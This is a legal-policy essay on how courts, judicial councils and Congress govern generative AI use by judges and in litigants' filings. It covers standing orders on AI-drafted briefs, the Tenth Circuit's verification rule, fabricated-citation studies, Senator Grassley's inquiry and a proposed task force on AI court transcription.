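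The Supreme Court refused to intervene. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Chandler had not asked the council or any other court for relief and seemed to have accepted the division of work, so the majority did not decide whether the council had exceeded its powers. Burger did write that judges need complete independence in deciding cases and in "any phase of the decisional function". But he denied that each judge could be the "absolute ruler of his manner of conducting judicial business". His examples of administrative matters were when and where judges hold court and how long they may delay a decision.

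Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black dissented. Douglas argued that a federal judge, once in office, is "independent of every other judge". Black argued that impeachment by Congress is the only way to disqualify a judge from his work, in whole or in part. If they were right, a circuit council could not enforce an AI policy by taking cases away from a trial judge.

Burger's distinction is sensible but does not resolve the hardest cases about AI, because preparing a decision is both a phase of deciding and a way of conducting business. The Fifth Circuit addressed part of the problem in *In re McBryde* (1997), when it made a chief trial judge in Texas return two cases he had taken from a colleague. The chief judge's power to divide the court's work did not let him move cases because he disagreed with how the colleague was handling them. An AI policy would fail for the same reason if a chief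 judge used it to take cases from a judge whose rulings he disliked.

### Discipline and codes of conduct

Congress partly answered the *Chandler* dissenters in the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. Anyone can file a complaint against a federal judge, and the circuit's chief judge reviews it first. If the complaint goes further, a committee investigates. The council can then reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but it cannot remove a judge with life tenure. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld this system in 2001, in another case that McBryde brought. The penalty can be severe. Pauline Newman, an appeals judge, has received no new cases since her colleagues suspended her in 2023 for refusing to cooperate with an inquiry into her fitness. Law360's *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill* reports that her suspension has led to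 a bill to change the act.

The act protects decisional independence by letting the chief judge dismiss complaints that are directly related to the merits of a ruling. A complaint that a judge's AI-assisted opinion got the law wrong would probably be dismissed on that ground, so the party would have to appeal instead. A complaint that the judge uploaded a sealed medical file to a public chatbot would not be dismissed on that ground, because the upload would be wrong whatever the ruling.

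Bankruptcy and magistrate judges have less protection than trial judges with life tenure. They serve fixed terms, and other judges can remove them for misconduct, so administrators could put much more pressure on them to follow an AI policy.

Codes of conduct already limit how judges prepare decisions. The American Bar Association's model code, which most states have adapted, prohibits judges from investigating the facts of a case on their own. It lets them consult court staff but requires them to decide cases themselves. A judge who asked a chatbot to search the web for information about a defendant could break the code even if the court had no AI policy. New York's committee is studying when reliance on AI becomes as improper as handing a decision to a staff member, and whether judges should have to disclose AI use.

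These codes weaken the argument that preparation is entirely a judge's own business. But their prohibitions protect the parties, who cannot answer evidence they never see, and an order about software needs a similarly good reason.

### An order on data and an order on outlines

A circuit council order that forbids judges and staff to enter sealed filings into AI tools the court has not approved should be valid. Sealed records contain other people's secrets, which judges have no personal right to share, and the order leaves judges free to reach any result and to work in many other ways. Technology staff can do much of the enforcement by blocking unapproved sites on the court's network, without reading anyone's drafts.

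Even this order could go too far. If the court approved no tools, a confidentiality rule as broad as New York's would prevent judges from using AI on any filing. If the court approved only one tool, the choice of vendor would influence what judges read. The council could defend the order more easily if it approved several tools and let judges ask for others.

If the council forbade judges to use AI to outline their opinions, defenders of the ban could point out that administrators already affect how judges prepare decisions, for example by limiting the number of law clerks. They could add that the ban favours neither side in a case, and that a judge can make an outline by hand.

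The objections are stronger. An outline sets out the issues and the sequence in which the judge will address them, so making one is part of deciding. A staffing limit restricts the help available to a judge but does not tell her how to organise her thoughts. The order would also be hard to enforce without inspecting her drafts or her prompts, which might intrude more than the prohibition itself. The national logging standard was written for security, but an administrator could be tempted to use such records to check compliance. A council that issued the order to a judge with life tenure would probably exceed its power, although no court has decided such a case.

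State judges may have less protection, because many state constitutions put a chief justice or supreme court in charge of the whole court system. New York's policy avoids a direct conflict by placing its warning that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal research and writing in an explanatory section, separate from the binding requirements. The policy also lets judges and supervisors forbid people under their supervision to use an approved program for a particular task. A judge can clearly use this power over a law clerk, but it is less clear whether an administrative judge could use it over a trial judge.

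A council that wants to prevent another opinion with invented quotations could order every chambers to check quotations and citations against their sources before an opinion reaches the docket. This would be safer than banning AI outlines. The order would apply whether the errors came from a chatbot or an intern, and the judge could comply after choosing the result and the reasons.

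## Standing orders and local rules on AI-drafted filings

Court administrators' policies bind judges and staff, but not the lawyers and litigants who file papers. Judges regulate those papers through standing orders and local rules. A standing order sets requirements for all cases before one judge or court, and a judge can issue one overnight. A local rule applies throughout one court, which must normally announce the proposed rule and hear comments before adopting it. Since 2023 judges have used both to regulate filings drafted with generative AI.

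### Where the power comes from

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure run to 121 pages and still leave many questions open (Clopton and Levy, *Local Rules*, 2025). Congress lets the courts fill the gaps. Under 28 U.S.C. § 2071 (U.S. Code, *Rule-making power generally*, 2023), every court that Congress has created can make rules for its own business, as long as they are consistent with federal statutes and the national rules. The court must first give public notice and an opportunity to comment. If it finds an immediate need, it can adopt the rule first and take comments promptly afterwards (FindLaw, *Rule-making power generally*, 2024).

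The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 83. Rules by District Courts; Judge's Directives* requires a majority of a federal trial court's judges to vote for a local rule, and it prohibits local rules that simply duplicate a statute or a national rule. The circuit's judicial council can abolish a local rule.

Standing orders rest separately on Rule 83(b), which lets a single judge regulate practice in any manner consistent with federal law, the national rules and the court's local rules. The judge does not have to hold a vote or invite comments. Judges could also rely on their inherent authority, but that adds little because they cannot use it to contradict a rule either.

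Section 2071 forbids district courts to make rules except by the procedure it sets out, so a lawyer could argue that a standing order is an illegal local rule. That argument is weak against one judge's order, because Rule 83(b) expressly lets "a judge" regulate practice. It would be stronger if a whole district imposed a requirement by order without inviting comments.

Rule 83(b) bars a judge from penalising anyone for breaking a requirement that appears only in a standing order unless that person had "actual notice" of it in the particular case. The committee that drafted this protection in 1995 worried that lawyers might not know about such orders and that their volume could become a barrier. It suggested that a judge could send the parties a copy, attach instructions to a hearing notice, or issue an order in the case that adopts the standing order and explains how to get it. The committee's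 examples do not include posting the order on the court's website.

The notice requirement does not protect someone who files fabricated citations. Rule 11 is a national rule, so a judge can enforce it against them even if they have never seen the judge's standing order.

### What a signature already certifies

A lawyer must sign every filing in a federal civil case, or the party must if they have no lawyer. Under Rule 11, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments are sound, that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after investigation, that any denials of the other side's claims are reasonable, and that the filing has no improper purpose, such as delay.

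Someone who copies a case from a chatbot without looking it up has not made the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires, and the judge can sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the party responsible. In February 2026, the District of Kansas, a federal trial court, found in *Lexos Media v. Overstock* that all five lawyers who had signed for one side violated the rule, because the filings contained fabricated and misrepresented authorities that nobody had checked. The court released one of the five from further sanctions.

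Rule 11 does not cover discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but Rule 26(g) attaches a similar certification to signatures on discovery documents. Neither rule addresses how the signer produced the document.

### From Judge Starr's order to the Tenth Circuit's rule

On May 30, 2023, three days after *The New York Times* reported on the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on generative AI. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) quotes it at length. Starr required everyone appearing before him to file a certificate at the start of the case, promising either that generative AI would not draft any part of a filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. He would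 strike the filings of anyone who did not.

Starr's certificate also dealt with notice by having filers attest that they had read his requirements. But someone who had never heard of them would not file the certificate, and Rule 83(b) barred Starr from striking that person's first motion without telling them about the requirement.

Three more federal judges followed within ten days. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required disclosure if a party had used any AI "in any way" in a filing. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago wanted to know which generative tool the party had used and how. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade, which handles many companies' business secrets, required a certification that no confidential information had leaked through the program.

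In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to propose a rule on AI-drafted filings. The proposal, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*, would have required everyone filing a document to certify that they had not drafted it with generative AI, or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis". The court could have struck the document and imposed sanctions for a material misrepresentation, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Eyes Barring AI Use, Mandating Accuracy Check*. Many lawyers commented that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).

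Two years later, the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, heard a similar argument but still proposed a rule on filings prepared with AI in September 2026. In February, without any AI rule, it had fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 for a brief that cited several nonexistent cases and had referred her to the state's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-generated material that nobody had checked (InternetUA, relaying Reuters).

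The 10th Circuit posted the final rule on November 20, about a month after comments closed. From the start of 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Penalties include fines, paying the other side's legal fees, striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived and dismissing the appeal (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). Lawyers' existing duties changed little between 2024 and 2026, but by 2026 it was much harder to argue that they were enough.

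### How many orders there are, and what they require

By February 2024, federal trial judges had issued 23 standing orders on AI, and about 2% of the more than 1,600 judges had signed one, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. By November 2025, "hundreds of state and federal judges" had issued orders, rules or other guidance on AI, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one includes state courts and local rules. No official count seems to exist. Rule 83 requires courts to send their local rules to the Administrative Office, but this requirement does not cover an individual judge's order. Lawyers rely on private lists such as the AI Court Rules Tracker, for which an AI agent searches court websites every week and a Harvard law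 student checks the entries.

Yeary (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, surveys most of the range of orders but does not claim to cover them all.

- Bans. Judge Newman in southern Ohio and Judge Boyko in northern Ohio prohibit AI in preparing filings. The Western District of North Carolina requires a certificate that nobody used AI in the research for a document, except AI built into traditional legal research tools.
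- Disclosure. The Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, has a local rule that a brief must disclose the use of generative AI on its first page. Magistrate Judge Kang in northern California requires parties to identify the tool and keep records of the text it produced.
- Certification of accuracy. Judge Olvera in southern Texas uses nearly the same words as Starr. Judge Broderick in New York requires both disclosure and a certificate of independent review, from people without lawyers as well.
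- Reminders. In May 2025 Chief Judge Randy Crane of the Southern District of Texas reminded filers of their existing duty of accuracy in a general order, described in Crowell & Moring's *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*.

State courts have been moving towards requiring verification of AI output in filings. In June 2026 Connecticut's judges began requiring independent checks of any citation, legal authority or evidence that generative AI produces, with sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Texas has proposed requiring people who sign filings to represent that their citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated.

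### One brief in three courts

Suppose a lawyer uses the AI assistant in a paid legal research service to find cases and draft three pages of a brief. She reads every case, corrects one quotation and files the same pages in three federal courts.

| | Judge Cronan (2025), in *Individual Rules and Practices in Civil Cases* (New York) | Northern District of Texas, Local Rule 7.2(f) | Judge Newman's standing order (southern Ohio) |
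|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI | An "AI tool", with no definition | Generative AI | Any AI, except for information from legal or internet search engines and Microsoft office products |
| What she must disclose | A signed certificate stating whether anyone checked the filing and, if so, how | A notice on the first page, and the specific parts if the judge asks | Nothing, because the order prohibits AI |
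| Penalty | Sanctions on the lawyer, striking the filing, or both | None in the disclosure requirement itself | Striking the filing, fines, contempt or dismissal of the lawsuit |

In New York, a lawyer's software assistant clearly counts as an AI tool, but a grammar checker may count too because the rule doesn't define the term. Every lawyer whose name appears in the signature block must attach a certificate describing in detail the steps taken to verify the authorities and facts that the tool generated. The certificate doesn't have to name the tool. Omitting it breaks the rule even if every citation is correct. Failing to review an AI-assisted filing is also a violation, so a lawyer who hadn't checked the citations would have to admit a violation in an honest certificate.

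In the Northern District of Texas, a lawyer filing an AI-drafted brief would put a short notice on the first page under a prescribed heading. The local rule would not require her to certify that she had checked the brief. If she forgot the notice, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 83 would probably protect her client. It bars courts from enforcing a local rule about form in a way that takes away a party's right over an innocent mistake, and the notice looks like a matter of form. But Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, who sits in the district, has his own certification requirement, so a lawyer appearing before him might have to meet both requirements.

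In Ohio, it is unclear whether she may file the brief at all. The order allows the cases she found with the service, because they are information from a legal search engine. The paragraphs the service wrote are harder to fit within that exception. If she had drafted them with Copilot, the generative assistant Microsoft sells with Word, she could have argued that the exception for Microsoft products covered her, although Copilot can also invent cases. The most severe penalty is dismissal, which would punish her client for her choice of software even though the brief has no errors.

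She would not have to disclose anything in New York's state courts, whose rule requires only that she verify the content.

### Reasons for the orders

The most obvious advantage of standing orders is speed. Starr acted in three days, while the Fifth Circuit took about seven months to decide against a rule, and proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence is still years from taking effect. But these examples overstate the advantage, because § 2071 also lets a whole court adopt a local rule immediately and take comments later. A district that faced a sudden wave of filings citing invented cases would not have to leave the problem to individual judges.

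Yeary argues that modest fines after the fact have been wholly insufficient as a deterrent, and that the orders respond by moving the burden to lawyers before they file. A requirement like Cronan's may well make a careless lawyer stop, because lawyers must describe their checking, not just promise that they did it. Opponents can also attack that description if a citation turns out to be false.

The third reason is the judge's control of the docket, the list of cases the judge must manage. Checking citations takes time that the judge's staff could spend on other cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes courts that call fabricated citations an "enormous waste of judicial resources". Judges therefore have a fair claim to set conditions on the papers they read. That claim supports requiring lawyers to verify a brief's contents, but it gives much less support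 to a ban on AI drafting, which controls how lawyers work in their own offices whether or not the brief contains a mistake.

### Objections and replies

A few months after Starr's order, the computer scientists Grossman and Daniel Brown and the retired judge Grimm wrote a critique of such orders. They accept that judges have the authority to issue them, but their main objection is that the orders repeat duties which Rule 11 and lawyers' professional rules already impose. They argue that if the threat of Rule 11 sanctions does not deter a lawyer, it is hard to see what one judge's order would add.

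They are right that, legally, a bare certificate that citations are real adds almost nothing to a signature under Rule 11. But some orders cover matters that Rule 11 does not. Vaden's order is about leaks of confidential information, and Kang's requires counsel to keep records of their prompts to show that they have obeyed confidentiality orders. Wolpert replied for the Tenth Circuit that people were not obeying the existing duties. That shows that the threat of sanctions under Rule 11 is not enough, but it does not show that a second signature will work better.

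Grossman and colleagues also object to vague definitions. They ask whether a lawyer must report using the editing program Grammarly or a legal database with AI search. The problem persists in the Illinois 19th Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025), which defines AI as "any technology that simulates human intelligence". The definition includes machines that generate recommendations, which would cover the ranking of search results. Legal databases have used AI to rank results for decades, as the UNC Law Library notes. Even Broderick's order, which is limited to generative AI, refers in one place to preparing a filing and in another to drafting it, and Ropes & Gray infers that the duty may cover every stage except research.

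Better drafting can solve part of this problem. The Texas local rule covers only generative AI, and several orders exempt established legal databases. But according to the AI Court Rules Tracker, the exemption may disadvantage litigants who cannot afford Lexis or Westlaw, the two main commercial databases. It also rests on the assumption that expensive tools are safe. In 2023 Grossman and colleagues wrote that AI search features in such databases carried no risk of fake citations. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A real case that does not support the argument can mislead a judge as badly as an invented one, and is harder to spot. A duty to check every citation, whatever produced it, would require neither a definition of AI nor an exemption.

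Disclosure might also reveal a lawyer's work product, the private preparation that an opponent normally cannot demand to see. A first-page notice reveals very little, but an order to hand over prompts could expose which arguments a lawyer considered and abandoned. Grossman and colleagues did not say how much disclosure would be too much.

Standing orders on AI probably burden people without lawyers the most. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that a net 13.9% of recent federal civil complaints in its sample, excluding those on standard court forms, show signs of AI drafting. The figure misses less visible uses, such as research or translation. Litigants without lawyers gain the most from AI and are the least able to check its output. Many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and few subscribe to a commercial legal database. An order to check citations against "traditional legal databases"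 may require a service they cannot afford, although they can use CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, to confirm that many cases exist.

Judge Cronan asks more of people without lawyers than he asks of lawyers. His *Individual Rules and Practices for Pro Se Litigants* (2025) require them to explain how they used the AI tool, in addition to describing their checks. The penalty is lighter, since the only one listed is striking the filing. Cronan also provides a model certificate on the court's website, which makes compliance easier. Grossman and colleagues saw no problem with asking people without lawyers to disclose AI help, and compared it to existing requirements to disclose help from a lawyer who does not appear in the case. *The New Pro Se* suggests that courts should adapt their own work to the growing number of filings instead of restricting litigants.

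The last objection is that individual judges write the orders. In 1985 the committee responsible for the civil rules described single-judge standing orders as "controversial", particularly among practising lawyers, and hoped each district would set up a procedure for reviewing them. Forty years later, Yeary describes AI orders as a patchwork that is increasingly difficult to navigate. Grossman and colleagues propose that a court that wants an AI requirement adopt one local rule after public comment, because comments expose vague wording and unintended effects.

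Their proposal is the better procedure. Comments persuaded the Fifth Circuit to drop its rule, and the Tenth Circuit took comments and still adopted a rule within about two months of proposing it. But Rule 83 complicates their case, because a local rule may not duplicate a national one. If AI certificates only repeat Rule 11, as they argue, a court cannot adopt them as a local rule either. It would have to add something they want courts to avoid, such as disclosure or a description of the checks. A court that only wants to remind people of Rule 11 can put a notice on its website, which they also recommend.

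### Whether the orders reduce fabricated citations

No published study appears to have measured whether standing orders reduce fabricated citations. The available figures count the cases that courts discover, and they do not agree on the trend. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and found that the number was growing every year. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* cited a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from all earlier years.

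Yet Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who tracks such cases worldwide, has found that they decreased in 2026. This can be true even though the year's total is a record, if he means that the monthly number has fallen since a peak. He credits greater awareness and better software, not court orders.

Improvements in the software make it hard to isolate the effect of any standing order. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early versions were false, compared with 1.23% from the best 2024 version and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones, so each document took longer to check. The experiment ended with GPT-5.1, and current models may do better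 or worse.

Many federal courts assign cases to their judges at random. Researchers could therefore test the effect of standing orders by comparing filings before judges with and without them in the same district, and checking every citation themselves. This would be fairer than counting discovered cases before and after an order, which would be misleading because a judge who has just issued an order is likely to look harder for violations.

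Software could do part of the checking. The best system Liu and colleagues tested, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors they had planted in old briefs. Its combined accuracy score of 55% implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so people would have to review the warnings. It reliably detected cases that do not exist, the error most of these orders target.

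## Congressional oversight of AI in the federal courts

Individual judges and whole courts wrote rules on AI-drafted filings without waiting for Congress. Congress could have acted first, because it creates and funds the lower federal courts and can regulate their administration. In October 2025 Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, used Congress's mildest power, inquiry, by questioning two judges who had withdrawn error-ridden rulings.

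### Five tools

| Tool | What Congress can compel with it | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Testimony and documents, if a committee issues a subpoena; a letter compels nothing | In practice, a judge's account of how they decided a case |
| Publicity | Nothing | Any change, though silence can become embarrassing |
| Money | An end to spending that Congress refuses to fund | A pay cut for a sitting judge, which the Constitution forbids |
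| Statute | Publication, record-keeping, procedure and administration | The result of a case, or the reopening of a final judgment |
| Impeachment | A judge's removal, by a House majority and two-thirds of the Senate | Any particular conduct from a judge who stays in office |

Custom limits congressional inquiry into the courts more than case law does. In 1953 a House subcommittee subpoenaed Judge Louis Goodman of San Francisco, who appeared and read a statement from his court's judges refusing to discuss judicial proceedings. In 2023 Chief Justice Roberts declined the Senate Judiciary Committee's invitation to testify about ethics, and the committee did not subpoena him.

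The federal judiciary has to ask Congress for money every year. *Statement of Honorable Amy J. St. Eve* (2025) presented its budget request to a House subcommittee that deals with both courts and AI. In March 2026 the Judicial Conference of the United States reported that its budget committee had discussed the long-term cost of turning on AI tools in the judiciary's legal research contracts. Congress could refuse to pay for those tools, but that would not stop a judge from using a free chatbot.

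Impeachment is badly suited to AI mistakes. The House impeached Justice Samuel Chase in 1804, largely over his conduct of trials, but the Senate acquitted him, and Congress has generally left bad rulings to the appeals courts since. A judge who lied to a committee about using AI would be at greater risk of impeachment than one whose clerk used it carelessly. In 2010 the Senate removed Judge Thomas Porteous partly for making false statements to the Senate during his confirmation.

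### Senator Grassley's questions

Grassley wrote to Judges Neals and Wingate on October 6, 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, he asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI or entered nonpublic case information into it. He also called on them to put the original orders back on the docket.

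Both judges answered Grassley within about two weeks, without a subpoena. They addressed their letters to Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office, for him to forward to the senator. Neals (2025) presented his letter as information for the judiciary's own AI task force that would "in this way" also answer the senator. Writing to Conrad let each judge report to his own branch, but neither disputed Grassley's right to ask.

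Both judges gave him the facts he wanted. Wingate wrote that his law clerk had not entered any sealed or confidential information into the AI tool, and Neals wrote that his intern had no access to such information. Neither judge restored his original order. Wingate feared that people without lawyers might cite the faulty order, and pointed out that a copy was still on the docket as an exhibit to a motion. He could have addressed that concern by restoring the order with a "withdrawn" label on every page.

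The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) was more forthcoming, and its reply described the judiciary's unpublished interim guidance. The news site FedScoop attributed the disclosure to the inquiry. The office also acknowledged that it does not systematically track cases in which judges act against AI misuse in filings. It collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, because a statute requires it to publish them every year.

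### What changed afterwards

Grassley published the judges' answers on October 23. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* credits his oversight with the new checks in both judges' chambers, but the letters only partly support this. Wingate wrote that he introduced his checks "immediately", which suggests he did so in the summer, before Grassley contacted him. Neals did not say when he put his ban in writing.

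In a floor speech later that month, Grassley warned that Congress would "step in" if the judiciary did not fix the problem. He also said that Judge Cronan had adopted his disclosure rule "in the wake of my oversight", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. But Cronan's rule applies to lawyers and litigants, so it would not have prevented either of the rulings that led to the inquiry.

A year later, no permanent rules had replaced the interim guidance, and the courts had made little visible progress toward them. AI misuse was among the hottest topics at a meeting of judiciary leaders in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. Congress has passed no law on judges' use of AI, and Grassley will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. Law360's *Grassley Defends Rush To Confirm Trump Judicial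 Picks* describes his committee hurrying to confirm judges before then.

The inquiry still achieved more than some others. Whitehouse (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Conrad in May that he had twice urged the judiciary to reconsider its removal of a climate science chapter from its manual on scientific evidence for judges. His letters may have failed partly because he was in the minority and could not call hearings. But he was also asking the courts to reverse a decision, and Grassley, who had a chairman's powers, had no more success when he asked two judges to restore their orders.

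### The Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act

Other members of Congress introduced a bill on AI transcription on March 19, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) would create a task force to study speech-to-text software in every federal and state court. Senators Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate bill, S. 4154, and Republican Representatives Harriet Hageman and Pete Stauber sponsored its House counterpart, H.R. 7997.

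The attorney general would have 60 days to set up the task force through the director of the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. The director would appoint all 15 members:

- Four would be federal employees, drawn from five groups: the institute's own staff, Administrative Office staff, court clerks, federal judges and federal prosecutors.
- Eleven would come from outside the federal government. They must include a member of a professional association for court record-keeping, a civil liberties specialist, and a judge who has reversed a ruling because of a defect in the record. That judge must be a serving state judge or a retired federal one.

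All members would need expertise in making court records or in the technology behind them. Sitting federal judges could hold at most the four federal seats, and the director could give all four to prosecutors instead. Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bipartisan Bill with Sens. Wicker, Welch* (2026) calls the group "a task force of judicial experts", but the bill guarantees only one seat for a current or former judge.

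Within 18 months the task force would report to the attorney general and the two judiciary committees. It would have to assess whether the software changes the words of people with accents, dialects or speech impediments, whether it saves money, and whether transcripts should be labeled with the program and version that produced them. It could recommend reforms to all three branches but not impose them.

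Neither bill seems to have advanced. In June 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page for the House bill, *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), showed it in committee with no recorded activity, and the Senate bill was at the same stage. Both will lapse on January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, unless it passes one first.

### Objections to the task force

The Justice Department is a party to every federal criminal case, and its prosecutors use the trial transcript to defend convictions on appeal. The bill would let one Justice Department official choose everyone who studies how courts should make that transcript. This is probably constitutional, even on a strict reading of the separation of powers, because a body that only gives advice exercises no judicial power. But a defence lawyer would have good reason to distrust the body's conclusions.

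The sponsors could reply that the institute already does research on justice technology, that most of the members would be outsiders, and that courts could ignore the report. These are fair points, but they do not justify giving the judiciary no say in the appointments. The Judicial Conference could choose the federal members, and a body representing state chief justices could choose some of the others, with no drawback.

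Including state courts could also bring complaints that Congress is intruding on the states. That objection is weak when applied to a study, and leaving state courts out would exclude most American trials.

A harder objection is that the National Court Reporters Association, whose members could lose work to the software, lobbied for the bill. The bill bars outside members who work for or receive money from AI companies, but not people who compete with those companies. Cindy Isaacsen, the association's president, told FedScoop that the aim was to "pump the brakes" (*US courts would study AI speech-to-text under bipartisan, bicameral bill*). She said her local courthouse in Kansas is testing an automated system that has already had outages, and that a witness might have to repeat distressing testimony if the software missed it.

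Court reporters have a stake in the issue, but they also know better than most people how a transcript can fail. A spokesperson for Welch suggested a hybrid in which software does part of the work under human review. A useful study would test the programs on recordings of people with different accents, but the bill pays only for travel expenses and gives the task force no power to demand data from courts or vendors. The task force would probably have to rely on other people's research.

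### Cameras in courtrooms

Congress has a much longer record of trying to change what happens in courtrooms. On June 18, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved two bills on cameras by voice vote. The committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) lists only Senator Mike Lee as opposing them.

The Sunshine in the Courtroom Act would let presiding judges in all federal courts decide whether to allow cameras, and would protect the identities of witnesses and jurors. The Cameras in the Courtroom Act would require the Supreme Court to televise its open sessions unless a majority of the justices found that doing so would violate due process. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Judiciary Committee Advances Bipartisan Legislation to Shine Light on Federal Court Proceedings*, Grassley argues that cameras would increase confidence in the legal system.

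The Judicial Conference opposes legislation such as the Sunshine in the Courtroom Act, which would allow broadcasts from federal trial courts. Conrad explained why in a letter to Grassley, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Federal judiciary raises concerns over deepfakes when opposing courtroom cameras*. He repeated older objections that cameras can intimidate witnesses and jurors, endanger judges and cost a lot to install, and added a new one that people could use the footage to make deepfakes of court proceedings.

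The deepfake argument against courtroom cameras is stronger for witnesses than for judges. Many witnesses are private people with little footage of them available, while judges often speak in public. An official recording would also give everyone something to compare with a fake. Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for openness in the federal judiciary, responds that a judge can forbid filming of witnesses and jurors or order a ten-second delay. It also says that putting a camera in a courtroom costs nothing, which is an exaggeration because someone has to install and run it.

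In his letter, Conrad also objects to letting individual appeals judges decide whether to allow cameras. For nearly 30 years the Conference has left that decision to each appeals court, but it opposes a law that would transfer it to "any individual or panel of judges". Congress could therefore expect similar opposition to a bill letting each judge choose AI tools freely, even though it would impose no requirements.

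The Conference lets trial judges allow live audio only in civil hearings without witnesses, and Fix the Court (2026) asked it in January to extend this to civil trials. Members have introduced bills on courtroom cameras in a dozen Congresses over about 20 years. The committee also approved versions in 2011 and 2021, but the full Senate has never voted on one. Given this history, judges who heard Grassley's warning about AI could reasonably have doubted that legislation would follow soon.

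### The E-Government Act of 2002

Congress gave the courts direct orders about technology in section 205 of the E-Government Act of 2002. The Supreme Court and every federal appeals, trial and bankruptcy court must run a website with its local rules, standing orders, judges' individual rules and written opinions in searchable form. Courts must also put electronically filed documents online, subject to privacy protections that the act required the Supreme Court to write. The Court's 2007 rules require filers to leave out most of a Social Security number, for example. A court could postpone compliance if it explained why.

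The act already requires courts to post judges' standing orders on AI-drafted filings on their websites. It may also have given Grassley a better argument than the one he used, because he could have asked Neals and Wingate to comply with a law. The act requires online access to all of a court's written opinions, and both judges had removed opinions they had issued. It is unclear whether the requirement covers withdrawn opinions.

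Courts carried out most of these orders. The act allowed fees for online records "only to the extent necessary", and users of PACER, the federal courts' paid records system, sued over the charges. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the judiciary had spent some of the fees on projects the law did not allow, and the government later settled for $125 million. In June 2026 Fix the Court (2026) and other groups were still campaigning for another law, the Open Courts Act, to give the public complete access.

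### Orders that courts accept and resist

Federal courts have accepted requirements from Congress to publish information and keep records. They post their rules online, count sanctions in bankruptcy cases, and make the verbatim records of their sessions that 28 U.S.C. § 753 requires. That statute leaves the recording method to Judicial Conference regulations and the judge's approval, so courts could adopt or refuse AI transcription without a new law.

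Courts have resisted proposals that affect what happens in the courtroom or move a decision away from the bodies that now make it. No bill on courtroom cameras has become law, so courts have resisted only by lobbying. Judges would probably comply with such a law, though this is untested, and the Supreme Court might first review whether it is constitutional.

An AI statute modelled on the accepted orders could require the Administrative Office to publish its AI guidance and count sanctions for fabricated citations every year. Neither requirement would control how judges work. The count would give Congress evidence it lacks on whether the courts' own rules are working.

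## Judicial independence and guidance from outside the courts

Congress must pass a statute to make courts change how they use AI. Executive agencies, software companies and professional groups can try to influence courts with guidance, which carries no penalty by itself and which judges are free to ignore. But guidance can threaten judicial independence when money, software or a later law gives it force, or when its author has a stake in how courts decide cases.

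### How advice gains force

Voluntary advice can become the accepted standard of care. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote its AI risk framework for voluntary use. Texas then passed a law giving companies accused of misusing AI a defence if they had substantially complied with NIST's guidance. Judges could also be held to voluntary guidance. Codes of judicial conduct require competence without explaining what competent use of AI involves, so a disciplinary body might rely on whatever guidelines already exist.

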